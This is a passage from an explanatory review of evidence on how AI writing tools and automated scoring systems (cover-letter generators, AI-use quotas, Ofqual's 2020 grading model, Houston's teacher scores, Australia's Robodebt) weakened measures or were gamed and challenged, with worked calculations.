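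Tools that make a polished application easy to produce can also weaken the link between the application and the applicant's ability. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright tested this with human evaluators in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026). In 2023 they recruited 343 writers. About half applied for jobs in data science and management consulting, and the rest pitched business ideas in retail and education. Each writer had experience in one of the two fields but wrote for both, first without help and then with the option of using ChatGPT to improve the text. Another 801 people, who had experience of hiring or investing, estimated how likely each writer was to have relevant experience. They knew which texts ChatGPT might have improved.

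ChatGPT raised the writing from roughly the reading level of a final-year school pupil to that of a final-year university student, but evaluators' ratings rose only from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5. Some of that increase may have come from the chance to revise, since the version with ChatGPT always came after the unaided one. The evaluators seem to have allowed for the extra polish, because on average they put the chance that a writer had experience at 45% with or without ChatGPT, compared with a true figure of 50%.

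Cowgill and colleagues report that ChatGPT lowered screening accuracy by 4% to 9%. The 4% is the rise in evaluators' uncertainty, and the 9% is the rise in their squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to differences between very small errors. The plain average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be due to chance. When ChatGPT was used, evaluators were confident and right on 19% of pitches instead of 22%, but they were also confident and wrong slightly less often. The main effect was therefore to make them less sure. They were also willing to pay about 6% more for further evidence, such as a background check.

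The pitches were a poor guide even without ChatGPT. Answering 50% every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25, lower than the evaluators' error.

The theory in the same paper shows that a writing tool can also make applications more informative. What matters is who benefits most from it. Let v be the variance of expertise, g the variance of the boost that the tool gives different people, e the variance of random noise, and k the covariance of expertise and boost, which is positive if experts gain more. The correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch is

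(v + k) / √(v × (v + g + 2k + e))

Suppose v and e are both 1. Without the tool, g and k are zero and the correlation is 0.71. If the tool's boost has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to expertise, the correlation falls to 0.58, because some people use the tool better than others. With the same variance, the correlation falls to 0.35 if novices gain more (k = −0.5) but rises to 0.75 if experts do (k = 0.5).

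Overall, novices seemed to gain slightly more than experts, though the estimate fell just short of statistical significance. But among writers from countries where English is not a main language, experts gained more and evaluators became more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people who know an industry's English vocabulary can direct ChatGPT better than novices with similar English. Current models need less direction than the 2023 version did, so the result might differ today.

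### Who applies, and what happens over years

Automated assessment may change who applies as well as how applicants answer. Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, argue that the change in who applies could be the strongest effect of language models on hiring. In a recruitment field experiment by Mallory Avery and co-authors, the gap between the shares of men and women who completed their applications narrowed when an AI did the assessment. Survey answers suggested that expectations of bias were part of the reason.

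None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how automated assessment affects a career or an education. Participants in Nairobi could receive a different rule each week, while real borrowers have months to compare notes and find easier ways to raise their scores. An early version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), describes how the researchers tried to allow for this by discussing with each participant how to change different kinds of behaviour. But a discussion at enrolment is a weak substitute for professional coaching. Higher stakes would also justify more effort than a reward of half a cent per call or a place in a research pool. Studies of Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where people apply for real paid work, come closer to ordinary hiring.

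People can also change their abilities over several years. A pupil who expects a machine to judge her university application might give up drama for statistics at 14. She could become more analytical, so a high score for analytical thinking would be accurate, but she would miss what drama could have taught her. In the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), de Bellis warns that "we become what we believe AI wants to see". His experiments don't show this, since people's descriptions of themselves shifted back when they expected a human assessor again. To test the claim, researchers would need to randomly assign automated assessment to some schools or employers, then follow people's choices and abilities for years.

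## Natural experiments: signals that became cheap and measures that became quotas

On 19 April 2023 Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short remote jobs, gave some of its workers a button that writes a cover letter for any job post. The company hadn't announced the tool beforehand, and employers couldn't see who used it. The launch was a natural experiment because cover letters, a signal that used to take effort, suddenly took one click. In other cases, an organisation kept the same measure but attached a penalty or a benefit to a number that had mattered little before.

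### Tailored letters lose their value

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured how closely each letter matched the job post, giving each word in a text a weight:

weight = frequency in the text × log(N / (1 + n))

Here N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. "Website" gets little weight because it appears in so many posts, while "scrolling" is rarer and gets a lot. The tailoring score compares the weights in the letter with those in the post, and runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same mix of words. Before the launch, workers who would later get the tool averaged 0.11. One letter written with the tool scored 0.54, largely because it repeated what the employer had asked for.

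Before the tool launched, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than others for the same job was associated with a 17% higher chance of an offer. After the launch, the tool wrote 17% of all letters. The link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews, rose by 22%.

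These percentages describe changes in fairly small effects. A rise in tailoring from 0 to 1 was associated with a callback rate 3.7 percentage points higher before the launch and 1.8 points higher afterwards. Even before the launch, tailoring accounted for only 0.03% of the variation in callbacks.

Employers gave less weight to tailoring within the first month. Those who had hired on the platform before reduced it by 51%, and newcomers by 29%. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters. Some of those other letters were probably written with ChatGPT, but people who wrote careful letters by hand probably got less credit too.

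### Workers with and without the tool

Only workers who paid at least $8.95 a month for membership got the button, so Cui and colleagues could compare them with everyone else:

effect of access = change for workers with access − change for workers without it

Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a slow month for web design, cancels out. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and by 1.3 for the letters that workers wrote with it. The workers who had tailored their earlier letters least gained the most. Those one standard deviation above average in earlier tailoring gained only about half as much as the average worker. According to the theory from the ChatGPT experiment by Cowgill and co-authors, a tool damages a signal most when it helps the weakest applicants most, and the letters seem to fit that case.

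The comparison has two weak points. First, OpenAI released GPT-4, which also writes good cover letters, only a month before the platform launched its tool. Cui and colleagues therefore measure changes from the month between the two launches, which works only if the effect of GPT-4 had settled by then. Second, the groups were very different before the launch. Workers with access sent about 19 applications in each week they were active, compared with about two for the others, and had better reputations. If the groups' trends would have diverged somewhat even without the tool, the result for tailoring still holds, but the 5% increase in callbacks from access does not.

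More importantly, the 52% and 22% come from comparing the whole market before and after the launch, not workers with and without the tool. Cui and colleagues had to do this because workers without the tool also lose out if employers stop trusting tailored letters, and subtracting one group's change from the other's removes much of that effect. The two figures may therefore include the effects of GPT-4 and anything else that changed in the spring of 2023.

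Data from a longer period on the same platform suggest that the tool was only part of the cause. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model graded the cover letters on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had read the post and understood the task, and the five questions about tailoring counted double. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, scoring three points higher on the 18-point scale raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. The advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the platform introduced its own tool.

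### Whether employers were right to stop trusting letters

Callbacks reflect employers' decisions rather than the quality of the work, so a weaker link with callbacks doesn't prove that letters became less valid; employers might have overreacted. Galdin and Silbert have better evidence because they could see how jobs ended. Before ChatGPT, a hired worker whose letter scored one standard deviation higher was about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the spring and summer of 2024, the letter's score had no detectable relationship with the rating. The labels are selective because only hired workers get ratings, but the results suggest that employers' distrust was reasonable.

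The letters' scores varied more in 2024 than before ChatGPT, but the differences no longer reflected workers' effort in the same way. Workers used to spend about a minute and a half reading a post and answering it, and the same worker wrote a better-tailored letter when they spent longer. That time made the letter a useful signal, because workers who put more effort into applying also tended to put more effort into the job. Letters written with the platform's tool averaged 11.9 points instead of 5.2, and spending more time on them was associated with a slightly lower score.

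Time spent editing may still matter to employers. Cui and colleagues found that workers submitted over three-quarters of the tool's letters within a minute. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a letter, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference when the average was 0.44%. Perhaps the edits added something that employers noticed but measures of tailoring miss. Or workers may take more care over jobs that suit them, in which case the editing itself had little effect.

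### A simulated market without letters

Neither set of records shows how able the hired workers were. Galdin and Silbert estimated this with a model in which each applicant chooses a price and how much effort to put into the letter. Able workers find the effort easier, so they write better letters on average, and employers learn to treat a good letter as a sign of ability. The researchers fitted the model to the data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without letters.

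In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The drop is largest, at 24%, for able workers with high costs, because they can't compete on price either.

These results are simulated, and the model infers each worker's ability from prices and time spent rather than from tests. The simulation also removes letters completely, so the changes it shows are better read as what might happen in the extreme case. Real employers went on giving letters some weight. Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average price was $149. In 2024, it still helped as much as a $15 cut.

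On the real platform, Cui and colleagues saw no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to a hire or a completed project. The unchanged hiring rate only weakly contradicts the model, because the simulated rate falls by just 1.5%, as employers mostly hire different people instead of hiring nobody. The simulated 5% fall in wages would be easier to notice, and it didn't appear in the five months after the launch. Both sets of data also predate the much stronger writing tools of 2026.

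### A quota for using AI

A measure can also lose its meaning because an employer demands more of it. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave its office and sales staff an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 15% tried it in the first month. The company then required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. The penalty was a warning for the first failure and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of monthly pay, for repeated failures.

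By the end of June, 59% of employees had used the assistant at least once. But 12% of those who used it in a given month submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last working days of the month. The researchers had the text of every query, and 31% were either exact repeats of the employee's own earlier queries that month or unrelated to work. The query count had been a fair sign of interest while use was voluntary, but under the quota it mostly showed who had complied.

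In July, after complaints that the quota took too much time, headquarters sent a memo halving it to 100. Some branches treated the memo as an order and others as a suggestion. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight between August and December, and 15 kept the old quota until the end of the year. This confusion helped the research because in any month some employees had a quota of 100 while similar colleagues elsewhere still had 200.

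The estimate works like the one for the letter-writing tool. Suppose average use falls from 100 queries to 65 in a branch that switches, and from 100 to 94 over the same months in one that doesn't. The fall of six would probably have happened anyway, so the lower quota accounts for the other 29:

(65 − 100) − (94 − 100) = −29

The actual estimate was also a fall of about 29 queries per employee, or 30% of the average. Repeated and off-task queries made up 26 of the 29, about 90%. Useful queries fell by an estimated 2.7, which could easily be due to chance.

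This design is more convincing than the comparison on Freelancer.com. Branches that switched resembled those that didn't, use in both groups had followed similar trends, and employees in each branch kept stopping near 200 until their own branch changed. The finding about useful queries is less certain than it looks, though. The margin of error allows for a loss of about 12 a month, and when Gong and colleagues let each branch follow its own trend, the estimated loss was larger and close to statistical significance.

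Sales staff sold 7% more under the lower quota. Multitask theory would predict something like this, since inventing queries takes time away from customers. But the company had individual sales figures for only eight branches, and the plausible range for the increase is about 1% to 13%. The result held when the researchers left out any one branch. They couldn't tell whether the extra sales came from the time saved, from better use of the assistant or from a calmer end of the month.

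The study doesn't show whether the company would have done better without the quota, because all branches introduced it at once and there was no comparison group. The quota did get many people to try the assistant for the first time.

### School tests with consequences

Unlike the company's employees, who inflated their own numbers, school staff who administer a test may inflate their pupils' scores. Until 1996, Chicago's public schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills mainly to tell parents and teachers how children were doing. The district then began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and holding back pupils in some grades who scored too low.

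Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who changed pupils' answers or supplied the right ones. They had every answer that pupils gave between 1993 and 2000, and searched for two signs of cheating. One was a jump in a class's scores that vanished a year later. They ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 among all classes and calculated

fluctuation = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

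A class that ranks 0.95 one year, and whose pupils rank 0.10 the next, gets 1.71. If a gifted teacher produced the same jump and the pupils then made ordinary progress, ranking 0.50, the class would get 1.15. The other sign was an odd pattern of answers, such as half the class giving the same run of correct answers to the hardest questions while missing easy ones.

In honest classes the two signs are almost unrelated, so Jacob and Levitt counted how many more classes showed both than chance would produce. From this they estimated that serious cheating took place in 4% to 5% of classes each year. The true figure is probably higher, because when they tested the method by altering answer sheets themselves, it detected fewer than 60% of cases in which they had corrected six answers for half the class. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated classes in which good teaching had produced gains of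 the same size.

After the reforms, cheating also rose sharply in low-scoring classes but not in average or high-scoring ones, which had little to fear and so little incentive to cheat. Cheating was about 50% more common where teachers gave the test to their own pupils.

In spring 2002, the district let the researchers check their method by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows the average gain since the previous spring, in points on the test's standard scale.

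| Classes | Reading, original test | Reading, retest | Maths, original test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The district's average gain was 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in maths. The first group's extra gains almost disappeared on the retest. In the second group, weak teachers had apparently cheated to get ordinary results. The third group kept nearly all of its gains, so a large gain could be real. If the district had punished every teacher whose students improved surprisingly, it would have punished some of its best teachers.

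A retest of the same kind can't detect a milder form of score inflation. If a teacher drills only the skills that the Iowa test covers, the class will do well on the retest too, and the weakness will appear only on a different test. Jacob and Levitt cite earlier research documenting teaching to the test and a shift away from untested subjects, but they didn't measure either themselves. Some of the honest classes' gains may have been limited to the skills the test covered.

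### A poverty score with a known formula

In Colombia, the officials who collected the data stood to gain from it. From 1994, local governments interviewed poor households and gave each family a score from 0, the poorest, to 100, based on its housing, utilities, education, income and family make-up. In towns and cities, families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and software, but local officials chose when to hold the interviews and processed the answers.

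Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found two stages of abuse. At first, many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and some local politicians held interviews around election time. This was opportunistic but did not change the scores. Then, some time after July 1997, local officials received the scoring formula. From 1998, a sharp drop appeared in the distribution of scores, with many families at or just below 47 and far fewer just above it. The drop grew steeper until 2003.

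The details point to officials more than to families who lied about their possessions. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. In most of the records the score matches the answers, so whoever changed the score must usually have changed the answers too. A check that only recalculated the scores would have missed those changes. Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, of whom 97% fell below the cutoff. In a national survey from 1993, which gave nobody a reason to cheat, only half did.

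The cliff was larger where mayoral elections were closer, as one would expect if politicians were trading eligibility for votes. There is weaker evidence that it was smaller where newspapers sold more copies and where there were more community organisations.

Other explanations fit badly. The formula doesn't produce a bulge below 47 by itself. Colombia's 1999 recession could have made many families poorer, but it wouldn't have stopped their scores at exactly 47. When the researchers applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, they found no cliff. Local governments also didn't move on to poorer areas over time.

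In a 2010 draft of the article, Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of around 7% of the health and social security budget. Some of them may have needed the help, since a questionnaire about housing and schooling is an imperfect guide to poverty. But the changes helped people whom politicians favoured, and the money could have gone to poorer families.

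### Which measures recovered

The Chicago test recovered most fully as a measure. Its questions still tested what pupils knew, and the problem was the people handling the answer sheets, so supervision was enough to make the scores accurate again. Jacob and Levitt thought that ordinary safeguards, such as those used for college admission tests, could prevent most of this cheating at fairly low cost.

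Under the lower quota, the query count regained only part of its value as a measure. The share of repeated and off-task queries fell from 31% to 18%, but 11% of users now submitted exactly 100 queries, so the count was still a poor measure for most people. It became more informative about the keenest users. A quarter of users went past 110, whereas only 5% had gone past 220 under the old quota, and users gain nothing from queries beyond the quota unless those queries are useful. An employer that wants to know who finds the assistant helpful would learn more from those extra queries than from the total.

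In 2003 Colombia replaced its score with one based on a new questionnaire. The government kept the new formula secret and restricted interviews before elections in some places. Secrecy addresses the problem of officials working backwards from a score of 47, but Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found individuals manipulating the second version as well. Chicago's remedy might have worked better in Colombia than a secret formula, since local officials could still enter false answers without knowing exactly what each was worth.

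Schools can lock up answer sheets and companies can halve quotas, but employers can't make cover letters slow to write again. They turned instead to track records, which are harder to produce with a click. In Galdin and Silbert's data, employers valued a reputation one standard deviation better as much as a $28 price cut before ChatGPT and a $46 cut in 2024. The switch made sense for each employer because reputation still predicted five-star ratings after letters had stopped doing so.

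### What the switch cost newcomers

This switch hurts workers with no track record. Suppose a newcomer's letter is one standard deviation better than an established rival's, but her reputation is one standard deviation worse. Galdin and Silbert estimate that before ChatGPT, she could match the rival's chances by bidding about $2 less. In 2024 she would have had to bid about $31 less, on jobs whose winning bids averaged a little over $100.

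She would also have had more competition. Applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, and the share from people who had never won a job on the platform rose from 13% to 21%. Neither study measured how newcomers' chances of a first job changed, so the harm to them is likely but unproven. If newcomers are harmed, the harm will tend to persist, because employers now choose workers by their reviews, and workers need jobs to earn reviews.

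Able newcomers have the most to lose. In the model, reputation and the other facts on a worker's profile explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, so an employer who relies on them will overlook many good people. Cui and colleagues expect the loss to be worse in markets without reviews, such as college admissions and first jobs. Galdin and Silbert suggest screening that AI can't game, or contracts that encourage employers to try people out on short jobs. A trial costs more than reading a letter, but it lets a newcomer show what she can do.

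## Case reports: scoring systems that were withdrawn or challenged

Courts and inquiries can obtain documents that researchers rarely see, such as internal legal advice, so reports of failed scoring systems often show in detail how a proxy went wrong and who noticed. But these reports can't be used to estimate how often scoring systems fail, because systems that work don't prompt inquiries. Twenty reported failures could come from 40 systems or from 4,000. Some failures also go unreported because the people harmed never find out.

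### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of COVID-19, and England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to grade pupils. It aimed to give each pupil the grade they would most likely have received in the exam. Schools submitted an estimated grade for every pupil in every subject and ranked the pupils from best to worst.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why the regulator didn't simply use the schools' grades. At A level, the exams that pupils usually take at 18, they would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Some schools were also more generous than others. For most classes, Ofqual therefore kept the rankings and replaced the grades with calculated ones. The share of a class that would get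 a given grade or better was

P = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's recent pupils who reached that grade in the subject. The term q is the share that national data would predict from this year's pupils' earlier exam results, and p is the same prediction for the school's previous pupils. Together, q and p adjust for a stronger or weaker class. This adjustment is weighted by r, the share of pupils who have earlier results, this year or in the past, whichever is lower, so it counts for less when results are missing. The model then assigned the grades in order of rank.

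Suppose ten pupils at a school are taking A-level history, and 30 took it over the previous three years. Of those 30, three got an A, nine a B, twelve a C and six a D. This year's pupils have similar earlier results to those 30, so q equals p and the class gets the same mix of grades.

| Rank in class | School's grade | Calculated grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A* | A |
| 2 | A | B |
| 3–4 | B | B |
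| 5–6 | B | C |
| 7–8 | C | C |
| 9–10 | C | D |

This mix may be right for the school on average but wrong for the pupils in a given year. If each of the ten had a one in ten chance of an A, the class would get no As in 35% of years, exactly one in 39%, and two or more in 26%, but the model awards one every year. Even when the mix is right, a mistake in the ranking gives the grades to the wrong pupils. Recent research had found correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between teachers' estimates and actual grades, which is good but leaves room for many errors.

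A pupil's own earlier results affected her grade only through the class as a whole. In Ofqual's worked example, 36% of pupils in the top tenth nationally for earlier results went on to get an A*. Suppose Priya is in that top tenth and ranks first in a history class of ten, while her classmates resemble previous pupils. She raises the class's expected share of A* grades from zero to at most 3.6%, but the top pupil could get an A* only if the share reached 5%. A final national adjustment could move pupils who were close to a boundary, but it took no account of their individual work. The same problem affected pupils at the bottom. In Ofqual's example of a school with 35 candidates, whoever came last got a U, a fail, because a few earlier pupils had failed.

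Priya would have done better in a smaller class. Ofqual considered past results too weak a guide for very small groups, and measured a group's size by

n = 1 / (0.5 / pupils this year + 0.5 / past pupils)

The harmonic mean of 10 pupils and 30 predecessors is 15, the point at which the school's grades stopped counting. For three pupils and nine predecessors it is 4.5, and below 5 the school's grades stood unchanged. Between those thresholds, the school's grades counted in part. Teachers' optimism therefore raised results in very small classes but not in larger ones.

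The problem became public when pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. Schools could see which of their grades the model had lowered, though nobody could prove what those pupils would have got in an exam. Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 data, leaving out schools with fewer than ten candidates in a subject. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result. By that standard, a B counts as accurate for a pupil who earned an A, though the difference can lose her a university place. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the adjustments were similar in size for richer and poorer pupils, but adjustments can be similar on average and still leave many pupils in each group with the wrong grade.

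Within a week, Ofqual decided to give pupils their school's grade wherever it was higher, because the calculated grades "did not command public confidence", as its *Grading gaps in summer 2020* says. The share of A* grades therefore rose to at least the 13.9% that Ofqual had wanted to avoid. The change helped pupils like Priya, but it also favoured those with the most generous teachers.

### Houston's teacher scores

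Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district in Texas rated many of its teachers partly by "value added", an estimate of how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress. The target was effective teaching. The proxy came from EVAAS, a system owned by the software company SAS, which compared the growth in a teacher's pupils' test scores with the state average. It then divided the result by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate is likely to vary by chance:

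index = estimated effect / standard error

Teachers with an index below −2 got the lowest of five ratings. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district called teachers at or below −2 ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them. In practice, 20% to 25% of them left each year.

Such an index is unstable from one year to the next. If the standard error is correct, chance alone gives the index a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a teacher's true effect corresponds to −1.5. Her index will fall below −2 in about 31% of years, which puts her job at risk. In another 31% it will be above −1, which the district described as "no detectable difference" from average, or better. Over two years, she has a 43% chance of getting the lowest rating in one year and a higher rating in the other. Among 1,000 teachers whose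 true effect is average, about 23 would get the lowest rating each year by chance.

The index also depends on how many pupils a teacher has. Quadrupling the number of pupils roughly halves the standard error, so a teacher with few pupils might get −1.2 while an equally effective colleague with four times as many gets −2.4 and the lowest rating. The colleague's estimate is more certain, but it doesn't show that the colleague is a worse teacher.

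The teachers who sued the district also claimed that the method put teachers of high-achieving pupils and of pupils learning English at risk of lower scores (Education Week, 2017). They said that supervisors had to make their ratings of classroom teaching match the value-added scores. The district denied this, and the court did not resolve the dispute. If the teachers were right, a good classroom rating could no longer show that a low value-added score was wrong, because the two weren't independent.

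Teachers had no way to find a mistake in their own scores. SAS treated its code as a trade secret and wouldn't show it even to the district, which didn't check the scores it received. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district also told staff that it couldn't correct one teacher's score without paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other scores.

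The union and several teachers sued in 2014. In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith held that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. He allowed them to pursue their claim that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. But he did not find that the scores were wrong, and he rejected the claim that they were too poor to be a rational basis for decisions, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' experts had agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effects on test results.

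Houston's school district ended its contract with SAS in 2016. In the October 2017 settlement, it agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they couldn't independently test or challenge (announcement in Ravitch, 2017, *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*). It also paid $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The settlement would still allow the district to use a value-added score that teachers could check, even if the score was unstable.

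### Robodebt in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. It was meant to measure how much each person should have received, which by law depended on their earnings in each fortnight. The scheme estimated those earnings by taking the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and dividing it evenly among the fortnights.

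Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. Mia is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year. She correctly reports that she has no income and receives $500 each time. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns $26,000 by the end of the year. If her employer gives the whole year as the period of work, the system spreads this over 26 fortnights and assumes that she earned $1,000 in every one. Her benefit should then have been only $75 a fortnight, so she appears to owe

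13 × ($500 − $75) = $5,525

A 10% penalty brings the bill to $6,077.50. Mia was entitled to every dollar she received, and both her reports and her employer's total are correct.

Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. But Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed official data for the later inquiry, found that almost nobody who had income while on benefits had completely stable earnings (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*).

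The Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the inquiry's overview, which describes how the scheme treated mismatches between welfare and tax records as proof of debt, rather than as a reason to investigate. The welfare department had long compared its records with the tax office's, but before Robodebt, staff investigated the most suspicious cases, about 20,000 a year. Under Robodebt, the system automatically averaged a person's income unless they could explain the difference. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people got in touch. Later, some people who responded online confirmed that the annual total was right, without knowing that the system would use their answer to calculate a debt. Others needed payslips up to five years old, though the department's website had told people to keep them for six months.

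By late January 2017, 76% of those who had gone through the new online system had debts based on averaging, and newspapers were reporting many debts that were plainly wrong. The department's lawyers and policy staff had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law and could produce incorrect debts. The proposal that went to the cabinet didn't mention averaging.

Several official checks then failed to stop the scheme. A tribunal cancelled some debts because averaged income didn't prove anyone had been overpaid. The department corrected those cases and continued with the others. This was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. Ministers cited that report for years. In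 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, but the department neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it.

Two Federal Court cases forced the government to stop raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019. In the first, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said that averaged income couldn't establish a debt without other evidence. The government settled the second case and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion.

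The royal commission, an independent public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found dishonesty and collusion to hide that it had no legal basis. Even the commission couldn't give an error rate. Some people did owe money, and nobody knows how many of the recovered debts would have been too small to be worth collecting if officials had checked payslips.

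Stopping one faulty proxy didn't remove a similar one. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes "income apportionment", another practice the law didn't permit, in which officials spread a person's earnings across two or more benefit fortnights when it was unclear exactly when the person had earned them.

### Amazon's ranking of AI use

Amazon wanted its developers to work more effectively with AI, and in 2026 it set a target for more than 80% of them to use AI every week. An internal leaderboard called Kirorank scored employees by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI tool for programmers. The amount of AI use served as a proxy for useful work.

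The Financial Times reported that some employees had set AI agents to do pointless tasks to climb the ranking, and that this cost Amazon money in computing power. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* summarises that report. In 404 Media's *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated*, some employees admitted cheating, and one had done so after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. These accounts show that people inflated their numbers, but they don't show how many did so or by how much, as the study of a Chinese company's AI quota does.

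Amazon closed the leaderboard in late May, officially announcing that it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. But Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that it had created extra costs, and asked them not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI". A company spokesperson described it as an informal tracker that a group of employees had built, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026). However, it offered some official-looking rewards, such as internal badges for usage, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). Meta had closed a similar employee-built leaderboard in April, which gave top users titles such as "Token Legend", according to Fortune (2026).

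In October Amazon published a memo to its software engineers defending metrics such as AI use and the number of code changes. Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) quotes the memo as saying "we are all aware of how deeply flawed these metrics are". But the memo also says that measures of AI use have correlated well with the results that matter, and that engineers can reasonably consider them when thinking about their careers and their teams' performance. It doesn't say whether these measures affect formal reviews or promotions.

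The two positions are compatible, because AI use could be a fair guide across thousands of engineers even if those at the top of a ranking got there by running pointless tasks. Similarly, 50 faulty scores barely change the correlation in a pool of 10,000 applicants. The memo sensibly advises managers to check whether the heaviest users are also delivering more. But a correlation doesn't show that using more AI makes a team more productive, since productive teams may have more work to give it. If managers judge delivery by counting code changes, they are also checking AI use against another measure that engineers can inflate. Amazon has since adopted a measure that counts engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This is harder to raise with pointless tasks, but it depends on how the company decides what is useful.

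### What courts, inquiries and appeals can detect

How quickly people discovered a failure depended partly on what they already knew. Schools could compare the calculated grades with their own estimates, and Amazon could see its computing costs. Mia would know she had been out of work, but she might need an old payslip and a tribunal to prove it. A Houston teacher might suspect her score was wrong but had nothing to check it against.

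Courts can compel an organisation to disclose evidence, but they answer legal questions. In Houston, the judge could rule on the secrecy of the scoring without deciding whether the scores measured good teaching. He also declined to make SAS reveal its code, reasoning that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. In the Robodebt case, the legal question was almost the same as the question of validity, because the law defined the target as income in each fortnight.

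Appeals reveal errors in only one direction, because a pupil whose grade is too high has no reason to complain. The share of appeals that succeed also isn't the error rate for all decisions. If 100 people out of 10,000 appeal and 80 win, the other 9,900 decisions could be mostly right, or many could be wrong but unchallenged because people had lost their payslips or never opened the letter.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. If that body checked a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody had challenged, it could estimate how often the system was wrong.

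## Comparisons with human assessors

An audit can show how often an automated score is wrong, but whether to withdraw the score also depends on what would replace it. England replaced its calculated grades with schools' own estimates, which were more generous in some schools than in others. Human assessors also make errors, often larger ones than a formula makes.

### Formulas and experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. An expert can weigh the facts about the person and form an opinion, or a clerk can put them into a fixed formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and the formula did at least as well in almost all of them.

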